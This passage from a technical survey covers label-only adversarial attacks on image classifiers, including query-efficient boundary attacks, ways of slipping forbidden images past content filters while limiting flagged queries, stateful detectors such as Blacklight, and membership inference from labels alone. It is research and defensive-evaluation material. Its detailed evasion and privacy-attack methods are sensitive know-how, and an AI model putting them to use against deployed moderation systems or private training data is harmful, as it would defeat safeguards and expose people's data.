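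2. Tilt *θ* by 0.1 towards *u*₂ = (0.6, −0.8). The changes are (0.332, −0.025) and 3*a* + 4*b* is 0.90. The label has not flipped, so the sign is +1.
3. Average the signed probes: (−*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 = (0.3, −0.9).
4. Move *θ* against this average. With a step size of 0.5, the new direction is (0.85, 0.45), and a binary search gives a distance of 0.221.

Two probes and one binary search have closed most of the gap between 0.333 and 0.2. OPT would also have needed a binary search for each probe.

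On real images, Sign-OPT typically uses 200 probes per step, which take about as many queries as OPT's 20 binary searches at ten queries each. By the formulas for random probes in the previous section, a gradient estimate for a CIFAR-10 image has a cosine of 0.08 with the true gradient when it uses 20 exact slopes, and 0.20 when it uses 200 signs. The extra probes more than make up for the accuracy lost by keeping only the signs.

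Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, based on 100 images per test. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at the start, but Sign-OPT caught up, and its final adversarial examples were slightly closer to the original. Cheng and colleagues also tried a more elaborate estimate, which looks for a single direction consistent with all the signs, and found that it did about as well as the plain sum.

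Sign-OPT's convergence theorem is weaker evidence. It bounds the expected size of the remaining gradient by a constant times (√(*d*/*T*) + *d*/√*Q*), where *d* is the number of input values, *T* is the number of steps and *Q* is the number of probes per step. The second term does not shrink as the attack runs longer. With 200 probes per step on a CIFAR-10 image (*d* = 3,072), it is about 217, so the theorem alone does not show that Sign-OPT ends up near a minimum at ordinary settings.

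### RayS: choosing only signs

White-box attacks under an L-infinity limit often change every pixel value by the full allowance. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) therefore considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. Every pixel value moves by the same amount *r*, and the attacker has to decide which go up and which go down. A CIFAR-10 image still has 2 to the power of 3,072 such directions, so RayS flips signs in blocks. It starts with all +1s, splits the list of pixel values in half, and flips the signs in one half. If the boundary distance falls, it keeps the flip. After trying both halves, it moves on to quarters, eighths and so on.

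If four pixel values change by *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the label might flip when 3*a* + *b* − 2*c* − *d* reaches 0.7. Raising all four values by *r* makes the sum *r*, so the distance is 0.7. Reversing the signs of *c* and *d* raises the sum to 7*r* and cuts the distance to 0.1. This works because the best signs for neighbouring values match, as they often do in photographs. If the rule were 3*a* − *b* + 2*c* − *d*, the starting distance would be 0.233 and reversing the signs in either half would increase it. RayS would make no progress until it reversed the signs of single values.

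Like the Boundary Attack, RayS can expose defences that merely hide gradients. Chen ran it on several defences that were claimed to have record robust accuracy, which is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. He compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a popular white-box attack that has access to the whole network and takes many small gradient steps while staying within a fixed limit. Using only labels, RayS found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and robust accuracy was as much as 28% lower under RayS than under PGD.

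### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Sign-OPT, like HopSkipJump, draws its probes at random. In July 2025, Ma and colleagues added better guesses from surrogates, which are other networks that the attacker owns. At the point where *θ* crosses the surrogate's boundary, the attacker computes the gradient of the original class's logit minus the highest other logit. They proved that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's *g*. They call this gradient a transfer-based prior because it helps only if it transfers to the target model.

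Prior-Sign-OPT treats the prior as one more probe and keeps only its sign, so a good prior gets no more weight than a random direction. Prior-OPT uses binary searches to measure how fast *g* changes along the prior and along the combined random probes, and weights the two accordingly. For a prior with a cosine of 0.3 on a CIFAR-10 image and 200 probe directions in all, the paper's formulas give an expected cosine of 0.20 without the prior, 0.21 with Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.36 with Prior-OPT.

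In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with two surrogates reached a mean L2 distance of 13.4 after 2,000 queries, compared with 48.2 for Sign-OPT. In targeted attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT reached 10.8 after 20,000 queries, but Prior-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT, at 18.0 against 16.3. This is probably because a direction that leads to the target class in one network may lead to a different class in another, so the prior more often points the search in the wrong direction. The choice of surrogate also matters. Against Swin Transformer, one convolutional surrogate lowered Prior-OPT's untargeted distance after 10,000 queries from 9.9 to only 9.6, while five surrogates, most of them transformers or partly so, lowered it to 2.6.

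In December 2025, Xu and colleagues introduced ARS-OPT, which keeps Sign-OPT's probes but adds momentum to the attacker's steps. It keeps a second direction that accumulates past steps, estimates the gradient at a point between the two directions, and uses that estimate to update both. In an idealised version, the gap between the distance the attack reaches and the smallest possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*² after *T* steps, compared with (ln *T*)/*T* for Sign-OPT.

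That result assumes that *g* is convex, meaning its value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. But *g* depends only on the direction of *θ*, not its length, and a continuous function like that cannot be convex unless it is constant. The midpoint between *θ* and a very long vector along another direction *φ* points almost exactly along *φ*. Convexity would then force *g*(*φ*) to be no larger than *g*(*θ*), and swapping *θ* and *φ* would force it to be no smaller. The theorem may explain why momentum is worth trying, but the evidence that momentum helps comes from the experiments.

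Whether ARS-OPT finds closer adversarial examples than Sign-OPT depends on the model and the type of attack. On Swin Transformer, its mean distance from the original was 6.96, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT, after 20,000 queries in targeted attacks, and 7.21, compared with 9.90, after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks. On Inception-v4, its targeted distance was also lower, at 12.69 compared with 16.28, but its untargeted distance was slightly higher, at 9.30 compared with 8.79.

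RayS has also been improved in two ways. ADBA, which builds on it, avoids measuring every boundary distance exactly. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and queries both results at the current best distance. If only one of them gets a wrong label, ADBA keeps that one without further measurement. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues improved the starting direction and the blocks with DPAttack. It splits the original image into small squares and measures how much patterns at each level of detail vary from square to square. It then draws random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns and keeps only the signs. This gives patches of equal signs, which the attack flips whole. On an ImageNet picture, the search starts with 6,000 to 20,000 patches instead of about 150,000 separate values.

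DPAttack has the largest advantage when few queries are allowed. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. With 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of the images, ADBA on 22.5%, RayS on 16.5% and HopSkipJump on 6.0%. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack reached 97.5% and RayS 89.5%, and with 5,000 both reached 100%. Liu and colleagues say that drawing the starting direction takes no queries. However, choosing the best patch size for each image takes about 15 queries on ordinary networks and 25 on adversarially trained ones.

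They also proved that sign-flipping attacks of this type can approach the signs of the gradient, the direction FGSM uses. The guarantee for blind search is very weak. For a CIFAR-10 image, even with the most favourable constant, blind search needs about 15 trillion random sign vectors for a 50% chance of a cosine of 0.1. The guarantee for block search depends on how often the attack picks the wrong block. In practice, the attacker does not need the whole direction. Liu and colleagues cite results from SignHunter, a score-based attack, which suggest that matching the signs of the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients is enough to succeed on more than 70% of images.

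For targeted attacks, the main difficulty is finding any direction that reaches the target class. Starting from a direction of all +1s, RayS never found one on ImageNet within 10,000 queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) starts instead from a picture of the target class. It alters the picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and records for each pixel value whether the altered picture is brighter or darker than the original. These signs form a candidate direction. The attacker queries the model once, at one distance along that direction, and if the model does not return the target label, discards the candidate and makes another. RayS then refines the first direction that passes.

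Within 10,000 queries, this method found a starting direction on ImageNet in 42.0% of attempts with one target picture and 75.1% with ten. The variety provided by altered versions matters more than the picture itself, since RayS improved only modestly when Yuan and colleagues gave it the same picture without them. When they replaced RayS's refinement with cruder random flipping, the attack still succeeded on 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 38.9% for ordinary RayS.

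### Measuring how good the adversarial examples are

One way to judge an attack is to fix the query budget and report the mean or median distance between the adversarial examples and the originals. Cheng and colleagues report the median. Their attack starts from a misclassified image and only moves closer to the original, so it yields a distance for every image no matter when it stops. Ma and colleagues report means, as do Xu and colleagues. The mean can be much higher than the median. For one type of starting direction that Liu and colleagues tested, the mean L-infinity distance was 0.108 and the median was 0.072.

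The other common measure is the success rate within a fixed perturbation limit. Xu and colleagues reported both measures for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. After 10,000 queries, the mean L2 distance was 35.7 for Sign-OPT and 24.0 for ARS-OPT, but the success rate rose only from 19.4% to 30.7%. With two surrogates, the accelerated attack reached a mean distance of 8.4 and a success rate of 78.8%.

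A curve of distance or success rate against queries shows how an attack performs across a range of budgets, rather than at just one. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, which for success rates is the average over all budgets up to some maximum. GuidedRay's average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 54.6% for budgets up to 5,000 queries, compared with 33.8% for the best rival. For distance curves, a smaller area is better.

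The table gives the success rates Yuan and colleagues reported for attacks on ResNet-50 networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Bounce and Tangent are later attacks related to HopSkipJump that also follow the boundary. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under small changes. The L-infinity limit is 0.01 for untargeted attacks and 0.03 for targeted ones.

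| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, adversarial training, 5,000 | Targeted, TRADES, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1.9% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.8% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 51.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Tangent | 14.9% | 39.6% | 9.1% | 51.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Bounce | 18.8% | 46.3% | 10.8% | 69.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
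| RayS | 23.0% | 54.1% | 14.1% | 38.9% | not reported | not reported |
| GuidedRay | 28.5% | 56.6% | 31.3% | 81.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

In targeted attacks, RayS leads Bounce at 1,000 queries but is far behind at 5,000. It gets good results quickly on images for which it finds a starting direction, but on CIFAR-10 it finds one in only 41.6% of attempts. A paper could make either attack look better by reporting only one of these query budgets.

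Adversarial training cut GuidedRay's success rate from 81.0% to 5.7%, which is still more than four times the best rival's rate. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, do better. On other adversarially trained networks, Liu and colleagues' best untargeted version succeeded with 1,000 queries on 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 50.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 20.5% and 44.5% for RayS. Each test used 200 images, so the CIFAR-10 difference is four images.

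Sign-OPT comes last in every column, although it beats HopSkipJump in Xu and colleagues' untargeted tests with 10,000 queries. It probably ranks lower here because the table uses an L-infinity limit, whereas Sign-OPT normally minimises the L2 distance and may concentrate its change in a few pixels.

On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues let targeted attacks change each pixel by up to 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range, and GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of pictures with 5,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack typically took more than twice as many queries, but it succeeded on almost every picture within a limit a quarter as large. The comparison therefore does not show that label-only attacks match score-based ones. Anyone comparing these perturbation sizes with those of attacks guided by running time also needs to check which norm and limit each attack used.

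### Starting points, image sizes and early stopping

Part of an attack's apparent performance may come from its starting direction. On ResNet-50, before any refinement, Liu and colleagues measured a mean L-infinity distance of 0.518 for RayS's starting direction, 0.354 for ADBA's and 0.078 for their own. The limit was 0.05, so their attack started close to it.

The advantage of a good starting point can also fade as an attack makes more queries. When Ma and colleagues started Prior-OPT from an adversarial example that PGD had made on a surrogate, the mean distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries fell from 18.1 to 12.2. After 10,000 queries, however, it was 4.5, compared with 4.0 from the ordinary start. Targeted attacks can also benefit from having more target pictures. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one target picture to 77.4% with 30. In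 the main comparison, Yuan and colleagues gave the same single target picture to every attack except RayS, which does not use one in its original form.

Image size also distorts comparisons of L2 distances. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's untargeted distance was 8.79 on Inception-v4 and 9.90 on Swin Transformer, which is 13% larger. Inception-v4's input images are 299 by 299 pixels, while Swin Transformer's are 224 by 224. The typical change to each pixel value was therefore 1.7% of the brightness range on Inception-v4 and 2.6% on Swin Transformer, which is 50% larger. Both Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their success rates by setting the L2 limit at √(0.001*d*), where *d* is the number of pixel values in the image. This limit allows a typical change of about 3% at any image size.

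Attacks built on RayS usually stop as soon as they come within the distance limit, while an attack that minimises distance uses its whole query budget, so a larger final distance may only mean that the attack stopped earlier. Stopping early also affects query counts, because researchers usually average them over successful attacks alone. An attack can even lower its average by stopping before it succeeds on the hard images. In Yuan and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RayS and GuidedRay took almost the same average number of queries, 1,664 and 1,628, but GuidedRay succeeded on more than twice as many images. The median has the same weakness, so neither measure is very informative without the success rate.

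## Label-only attacks on deployed image classifiers

Most of the query counts so far come from attacks in which researchers gave images directly to a neural network. A deployed service also runs other software that resizes and compresses uploads, may penalize users whose uploads it flags, and can compare each query with earlier ones. These steps can make an attack harder than the laboratory counts suggest, but the size of the effect depends on what the attacker knows and how one measures it.

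### What preprocessing hides from the model

A service that accepts photographs of any size has to convert them to the size its network expects. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied how such conversions affect label-only attacks. Suppose the service shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest. Changes to the ignored pixels cannot affect the label. Cropping also ignores the margins. Rounding and compression use every pixel but merge similar values. If the service rounds brightness to 16 levels, 0.46 and 0.47 both become 0.467.

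Attacks like HopSkipJump rely on the labels returned for many slightly changed images, so they work less well when preprocessing removes small changes before they reach the network. The attacker then uses a query and gets back a label they already knew.

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, first alone and then behind various preprocessing steps. They compared ordinary attacks with versions that concentrate on changes that survive the preprocessing, and tuned the settings of both. The table gives mean L2 distances, measured on the image the attacker submits. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and learned compression uses a neural network to compress the image.

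| Preprocessing | HopSkipJump, untargeted: ordinary | Preprocessing taken into account | QEBA, targeted: ordinary | Preprocessing taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
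| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
| Learned compression | 25.1 | 15.8 | 78.6 | 75.8 |

Sitawarin and colleagues report that a single preprocessing step can make an attack up to seven times less effective, about the loss under bilinear resizing. Much of that loss comes from image size, since the same typical change per pixel gives an L2 distance 1,024/224, or 4.6, times as large on the larger image. HopSkipJump's distance grows by this factor under nearest-neighbour resizing, while the typical change stays at 0.9% of the brightness range. Under bilinear resizing, the typical change rises to 1.4%. The ordinary attack on a large photograph therefore adds noise that is not much stronger at each pixel, but it changes most of the pixels unnecessarily. Rounding and JPEG compression show the effect of preprocessing more clearly because they don't change the image size. They make HopSkipJump's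 distance more than two and a half times as large.

Accounting for the preprocessing fully restores the attack against cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing. With JPEG, HopSkipJump even gets closer to the original image than it does on the bare network, perhaps because rounding can enlarge a small change as well as erase one. But learned compression and combinations of steps still weaken the attacks, so Sitawarin and colleagues' general claim that their attacks regain full strength is too broad. When the service resized, cropped and then JPEG-compressed a large picture, QEBA's typical change was 16% of the brightness range if the attack didn't account for the preprocessing and 9% if it did, compared with 5% on the bare network.

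Extra queries did not make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In the tests with resizing and JPEG, QEBA's progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the ordinary version never caught up with the version that accounted for preprocessing. Operators also can't count on keeping the preprocessing secret. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify it using only labels from public models hosted by Hugging Face, ten per experiment. Identifying a resizing step took about 49 queries on average if it was one of the usual ones and 632 if it could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels. Identifying a JPEG setting took 70. An attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once and can then attack any number of images.

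### When a flagged query costs more

A content filter or malware detector responds to some labels by taking action against the sender. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past the filter starts with one that it blocks, and every further query that it blocks counts against the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore put a separate price on flagged queries:

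cost = *Q*(total) · *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) · *c*(flagged).

Here *c*₀ is the small cost of any query, such as bandwidth, and *c*(flagged) is the additional cost of a query the system labels as bad. They ran the standard attacks on a ResNet-50 network and treated each ImageNet picture's original class as the bad one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L-infinity distance of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

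| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT send most of their queries to points around the boundary, and about half of those land on the side that the classifier flags. A higher share of RayS's queries are flagged because most of the sign flips it tries do not bring the boundary nearer. The attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries, but the gaps between them differ. The Boundary Attack needs less than half as many total queries as OPT, but more than three quarters as many flagged ones.

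Debenedetti and colleagues looked up Facebook's published rules in 2023 to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an ordinary one. Facebook blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. At seven violations per account, an attacker using RayS, which makes 244 flagged queries per picture, would use up about 35 accounts on one picture. By contrast, a user could upload 1,000 harmless photographs to a single album. From such limits, they guess that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones, though platforms reveal little about their filters.

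Attackers can also reduce flagged queries by making more permitted ones. A binary search for the boundary lands on the flagged side about half the time, whereas a slow approach from the permitted side needs only one flagged query but many more permitted ones. With this change and an earlier stop to the search, RayS needed about 103 flagged queries instead of 244, while its total rose by roughly 60. The trade is much worse for HopSkipJump. The reported ratios imply that its flagged queries fall from 953 to about 610, while its total rises from 1,752 to more than 1.1 million. This helps the attacker only if a flagged query is at least 3,300 times as harmful to the attack as an ordinary one. That ratio is within the guessed range, so nobody can say whether the trade would be worthwhile.

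*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may also have safeguards that don't use machine learning. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that attacks which minimise only flagged queries can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged, and it seeks to limit both kinds by trading one off against the other.

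Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had marked as unsuitable. To reach a median change of 32/255, RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the modified version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The changes were noticeable and four times the size of those in the laboratory test. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect they had to be larger because of the rounding in ordinary image files, which prevents RayS from measuring improvements smaller than 1/255. Two hundred pictures is a far better sample than the handful used in earlier tests on commercial services. However, this service charged the same for every query and did not penalize users for flagged ones, so the test measures how many flagged queries an attack makes but not whether the attack would work on a platform that acts on them.

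### Comparing each query with earlier ones

An operator can also look for the attack itself, because an attacker searching for the decision boundary has to send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users seldom do. An early defence, Stateful Detection, searched for such pictures within each account and banned the account when it found them. In one example, an attacker who switched accounts after each ban still got answers to 322 of 328 queries.

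*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with all recent ones, whoever sent them. Comparing whole images would be too slow, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint.

1. Round the pixel values to a few levels, 50 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window along it, one value at a time. With a window of 20 values, a CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 overlapping pieces.
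3. Turn each piece into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret random value. Identical pieces give the same number, slightly different pieces give unrelated numbers, and nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the pixels.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of these numbers with any single earlier query.

Each pixel value belongs to at most 20 pieces. If ten values change enough to alter their rounded values, at most 200 of the 3,053 pieces change, and on average only about three of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint change. Fingerprints for a million queries take about 2 gigabytes, and searching 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds.

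Blacklight refuses to answer the queries it flags, so the share of attack queries it catches matters more than how soon it notices the attack. The table gives results from the 2020 preprint for three label-only attacks, each run on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 50 ImageNet images. The first row shows results for the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates scores by adding noise to an image and counting the labels returned.

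| Attack | CIFAR-10: queries caught | Queries until detection | ImageNet: queries caught | Queries until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label counting | 98.4% | 2 | 95.2% | 6 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 28 | 94.9% | 48 |
| HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 6 | 98.3% | 7 |

In the version published in 2022, Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks, including QEBA and some that use scores. It detected all of them, typically after two to nine queries, or just under 50 for the Boundary Attack. It caught more than 90% of the queries from every attack except the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight refused the queries it caught, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying. That result is weaker evidence about label counting on ImageNet in the preprint, which limited each attack to 100,000 queries, because more than half of those attacks failed to finish within the limit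 even without a defence.

In later evaluations, attackers who adapted to the defence made similarity-based detectors less effective. These detectors also raise false alarms. The preprint reports a rate below 0.1%, but that figure comes from standard test collections, whose pictures rarely resemble one another. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added fixed-camera stills, which share most of their background. At its default settings, Blacklight's false-positive rate averaged 0.31 in the CIFAR-10 test and 0.42 in the ImageNet test. The paper defines this rate once as the share of harmless queries that are flagged and once as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, so the figures are hard to interpret exactly. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to avoid false alarms, it caught only 67% and 54% of the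 attack queries in the two tests.

Their own detector first collects similar queries and then checks how the model's score for one label changes from query to query. The operator can see these scores even if users get only labels. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, whereas the scores for camera stills mostly fluctuate at random. The detector raises an alarm if a standard statistical test finds such dependence between scores. This method cut the false-positive rate to 0.00 and 0.06 while still catching nearly all the attack queries. It also raised no alarms on 100 sequences of 50 successive stills, although a gradually changing scene, such as a slow sunset, might be harder to distinguish from an attack.

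The extra check delays detection because the detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run the test. On average, it identified attacks after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough against HopSkipJump, but DPAttack often succeeds within 50 queries, and Lee and colleagues did not test their detector against it.

### What an operator should count

An operator testing a deployed image classifier should submit ordinary image files through the same interface that users do, and measure the typical change per pixel on the submitted file. The testers should know how the system preprocesses images, since an attacker can often work this out in fewer than 100 queries.

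Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both total and flagged queries so that each operator can weight the two counts for their own system. The counts should include failed attempts. If 200 attempts produce 16,000 flagged queries and 100 adversarial examples, the attacker needed an average of 160 flagged queries per success, even if the typical successful attempt used only 60. An attacker can spread those queries over many accounts, so the operator should add them up across accounts and then work out how many accounts the attacker would lose to penalties.

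If the system also looks for similar queries, the operator needs to know how many attack queries the system answers before and after the first alarm, and how many harmless queries it refuses. The operator has to measure the harmless refusals on the service's own traffic, which includes bursts of near-identical holiday photographs and video frames. Li, Shan and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's moderation systems. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 refused uploads a day.

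## Label-only membership inference on classifiers

Early membership inference attacks relied on confidence scores, so researchers proposed defences that round the scores, return only the top few, or add noise. One such defence, *MemGuard* (2019), adds noise designed to cause errors in the program that the attacker uses to tell members from non-members. It limits the distortion of the scores and never changes the top class, so users see the same labels as before.

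Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, tested MemGuard on a CIFAR-10 network. They measured each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. MemGuard cut a score-based attack's AUC from 0.87 to 0.52, but their label-only attack reached 0.87 with or without it.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion at about the same time. It points out that the tests that supported MemGuard used attacks that were tuned on undefended models and relied on members having high scores. An attacker who knows about the defence can ignore the scores and use the labels, which MemGuard is designed not to change.

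### The correctness baseline

Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed the simplest label-only attack in 2018. The attacker guesses "member" if the model labels a record correctly and "non-member" if it does not. This guess is right for members that the model labels correctly and for non-members that it labels wrongly. If half the records are members, the accuracy of the attack is

(training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy)/2 = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

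Against a model with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the attack is 60% accurate. It takes one query per record, but the attacker must know the record's true label. Its false-positive rate here is 80%, because it counts every correctly labeled non-member as a member.

The baseline shows how much of an attack's success comes from overfitting alone. Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked a network trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Their best label-only attack was right 89.2% of the time, and the baseline was right 83.5% of the time. By the formula, a baseline of 83.5% means the network's test accuracy was 67 percentage points below its training accuracy.

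They also recommend the baseline as a check on defences. If a defence pushes a score-based attack below the baseline, the defence has only masked the scores, since the attacker would do better using only the label.

### Label stability and boundary distance

To beat the baseline, an attacker has to separate members from non-members among the records that the model labels correctly. The model's labels for these records don't reveal which are members, so the attacker queries altered copies of them.

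One signal of membership is how often the model still predicts the correct label after the input is changed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues applied small rotations and shifts to images. They rotated each image by the same angle in both directions, or used every combination of horizontal and vertical shifts totaling *d* pixels, which gives 4*d* + 1 images including the original. A small neural network then predicted membership from the pattern of right and wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, this beat the baseline by 3 to 4 percentage points at the best settings. Tiny changes rarely altered any labels, while large ones altered them for members and non-members alike. For other data, the researchers added random noise to numerical features, flipped some of the yes/no features, and counted how often the label stayed correct.

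The other signal is a record's distance from the decision boundary, which both papers estimated by running HopSkipJump on the record and measuring how far the resulting adversarial example was from the original. The attacker guesses "member" if this distance exceeds a threshold. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set the distance to zero for records that the model misclassifies.

In a linear classifier with two classes, boundary distance gives the same information as the score. The classifier computes *z* = *w*·*x* + *b* and turns it into a score of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and the distance from *x* to the boundary is |*z*| divided by the length of *w*. If *w* = (3, 4), its length is 5. A record with *z* = 2 then has a score of 0.88 and lies 0.4 from the boundary, while one with *z* = 0.5 has a score of 0.62 and lies 0.1 from it. Ranking records on the same side of the boundary by distance gives the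 same order as ranking them by score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this to hold roughly for deep networks, because these behave almost linearly close to a data point.

Training tends to move the boundary away from the training records. The usual training loss for a record is −log *p*, where *p* is the score of its true class. This loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps raising *p* even for records that the model already labels correctly. Some of that rise may come from scaling up all the weights, which increases the scores without moving the boundary. But a large network can also bend its boundary away from individual training records, which leaves a new record farther from the boundary only if it resembles them.

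Li and Zhang's measurements support this. On a heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Li and Zhang also estimated a guaranteed minimum distance for records in 24 networks. The average of this minimum was larger for members in 23 of them, but the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1036 against 0.1032.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* that distance from the boundary is an unreliable signal, because members and non-members can lie equally far from it. They count the iterations an adversarial attack takes to succeed on a record and guess "member" if the count is high. Their explanation is that members lie closer to the boundary, which contradicts Li and Zhang's measurements and is hard to reconcile with members taking longer to attack. The method needs no shadow model, but the attacker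 still has to choose a threshold.

### Setting the threshold

To interpret a distance of 0.5, the attacker needs to know which distances are typical for members and non-members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues learn this from a shadow model. The attacker collects data like the target's training data, trains a similar model on half of it, and measures the boundary distance of every record. The attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, so they can pick the threshold that best separates the two groups and use it on the target. This assumes that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's training data and knows the target's architecture and training method.

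Li and Zhang set a threshold without such data. The attacker creates images from random pixels, which are almost certainly not in the training set, and measures their boundary distances. With 100 of these images, any threshold between the 30th and 80th percentile of the distances worked about equally well, as measured by the F1 score. That score balances missed members against false accusations, so the result does not show that the threshold can keep false accusations rare.

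They also proposed a transfer attack that never queries the target about the record being tested. The attacker uses the target to label a large set of similar data, trains a shadow model on those labels, and runs an ordinary score-based attack on the shadow model. The shadow model tends to fit the target's members better than non-members, even though it was not trained on those members. On the heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the attack reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the correctness baseline. On CIFAR-100 and a set of face images, for which the attacker had relatively little data, it did no better than the baseline.

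### Accuracy and query counts

The table gives the attack accuracies that Choquette-Choo and colleagues report when half the records are members. The label-only attack uses boundary distance on MNIST and noise on the other datasets. Texas contains hospital records, Purchase contains shopping histories, Location contains places people visited, and Adult contains census data.

| Dataset | Correctness baseline | Score-based attack | Score-based attack against MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
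|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

Label-only attacks came within 4 percentage points of score-based ones on every dataset and sometimes beat them. On Adult, however, adding noise gave no information about membership beyond whether the predicted label was correct. Choquette-Choo and colleagues copied the small training sets of earlier studies, such as 1,000 images for MNIST and 1,600 records for Location, so most of the models were badly overfitted. The results show that labels can replace scores where score-based attacks already work, but they don't show that either attack works on a well-trained model.

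The label-only attacks in the table need many more queries. The noise attack used 10,000 queries per record on the four datasets other than MNIST. On CIFAR-10, boundary distance matched the best score-based attack after about 2,500 queries per record, which costs about $0.25 at the price Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite. With fewer than 300 queries, counting labels under noise worked better than measuring distance, and even with fewer than 100, the attacks beat the baseline by 4 percentage points. Li and Zhang found that HopSkipJump gave an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 after only 131 queries. The adversarial examples were still far from the originals, but they were already farther for members than for non-members. These queries also resemble one another, so a defence like Blacklight could detect them.

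### Why average accuracy misleads

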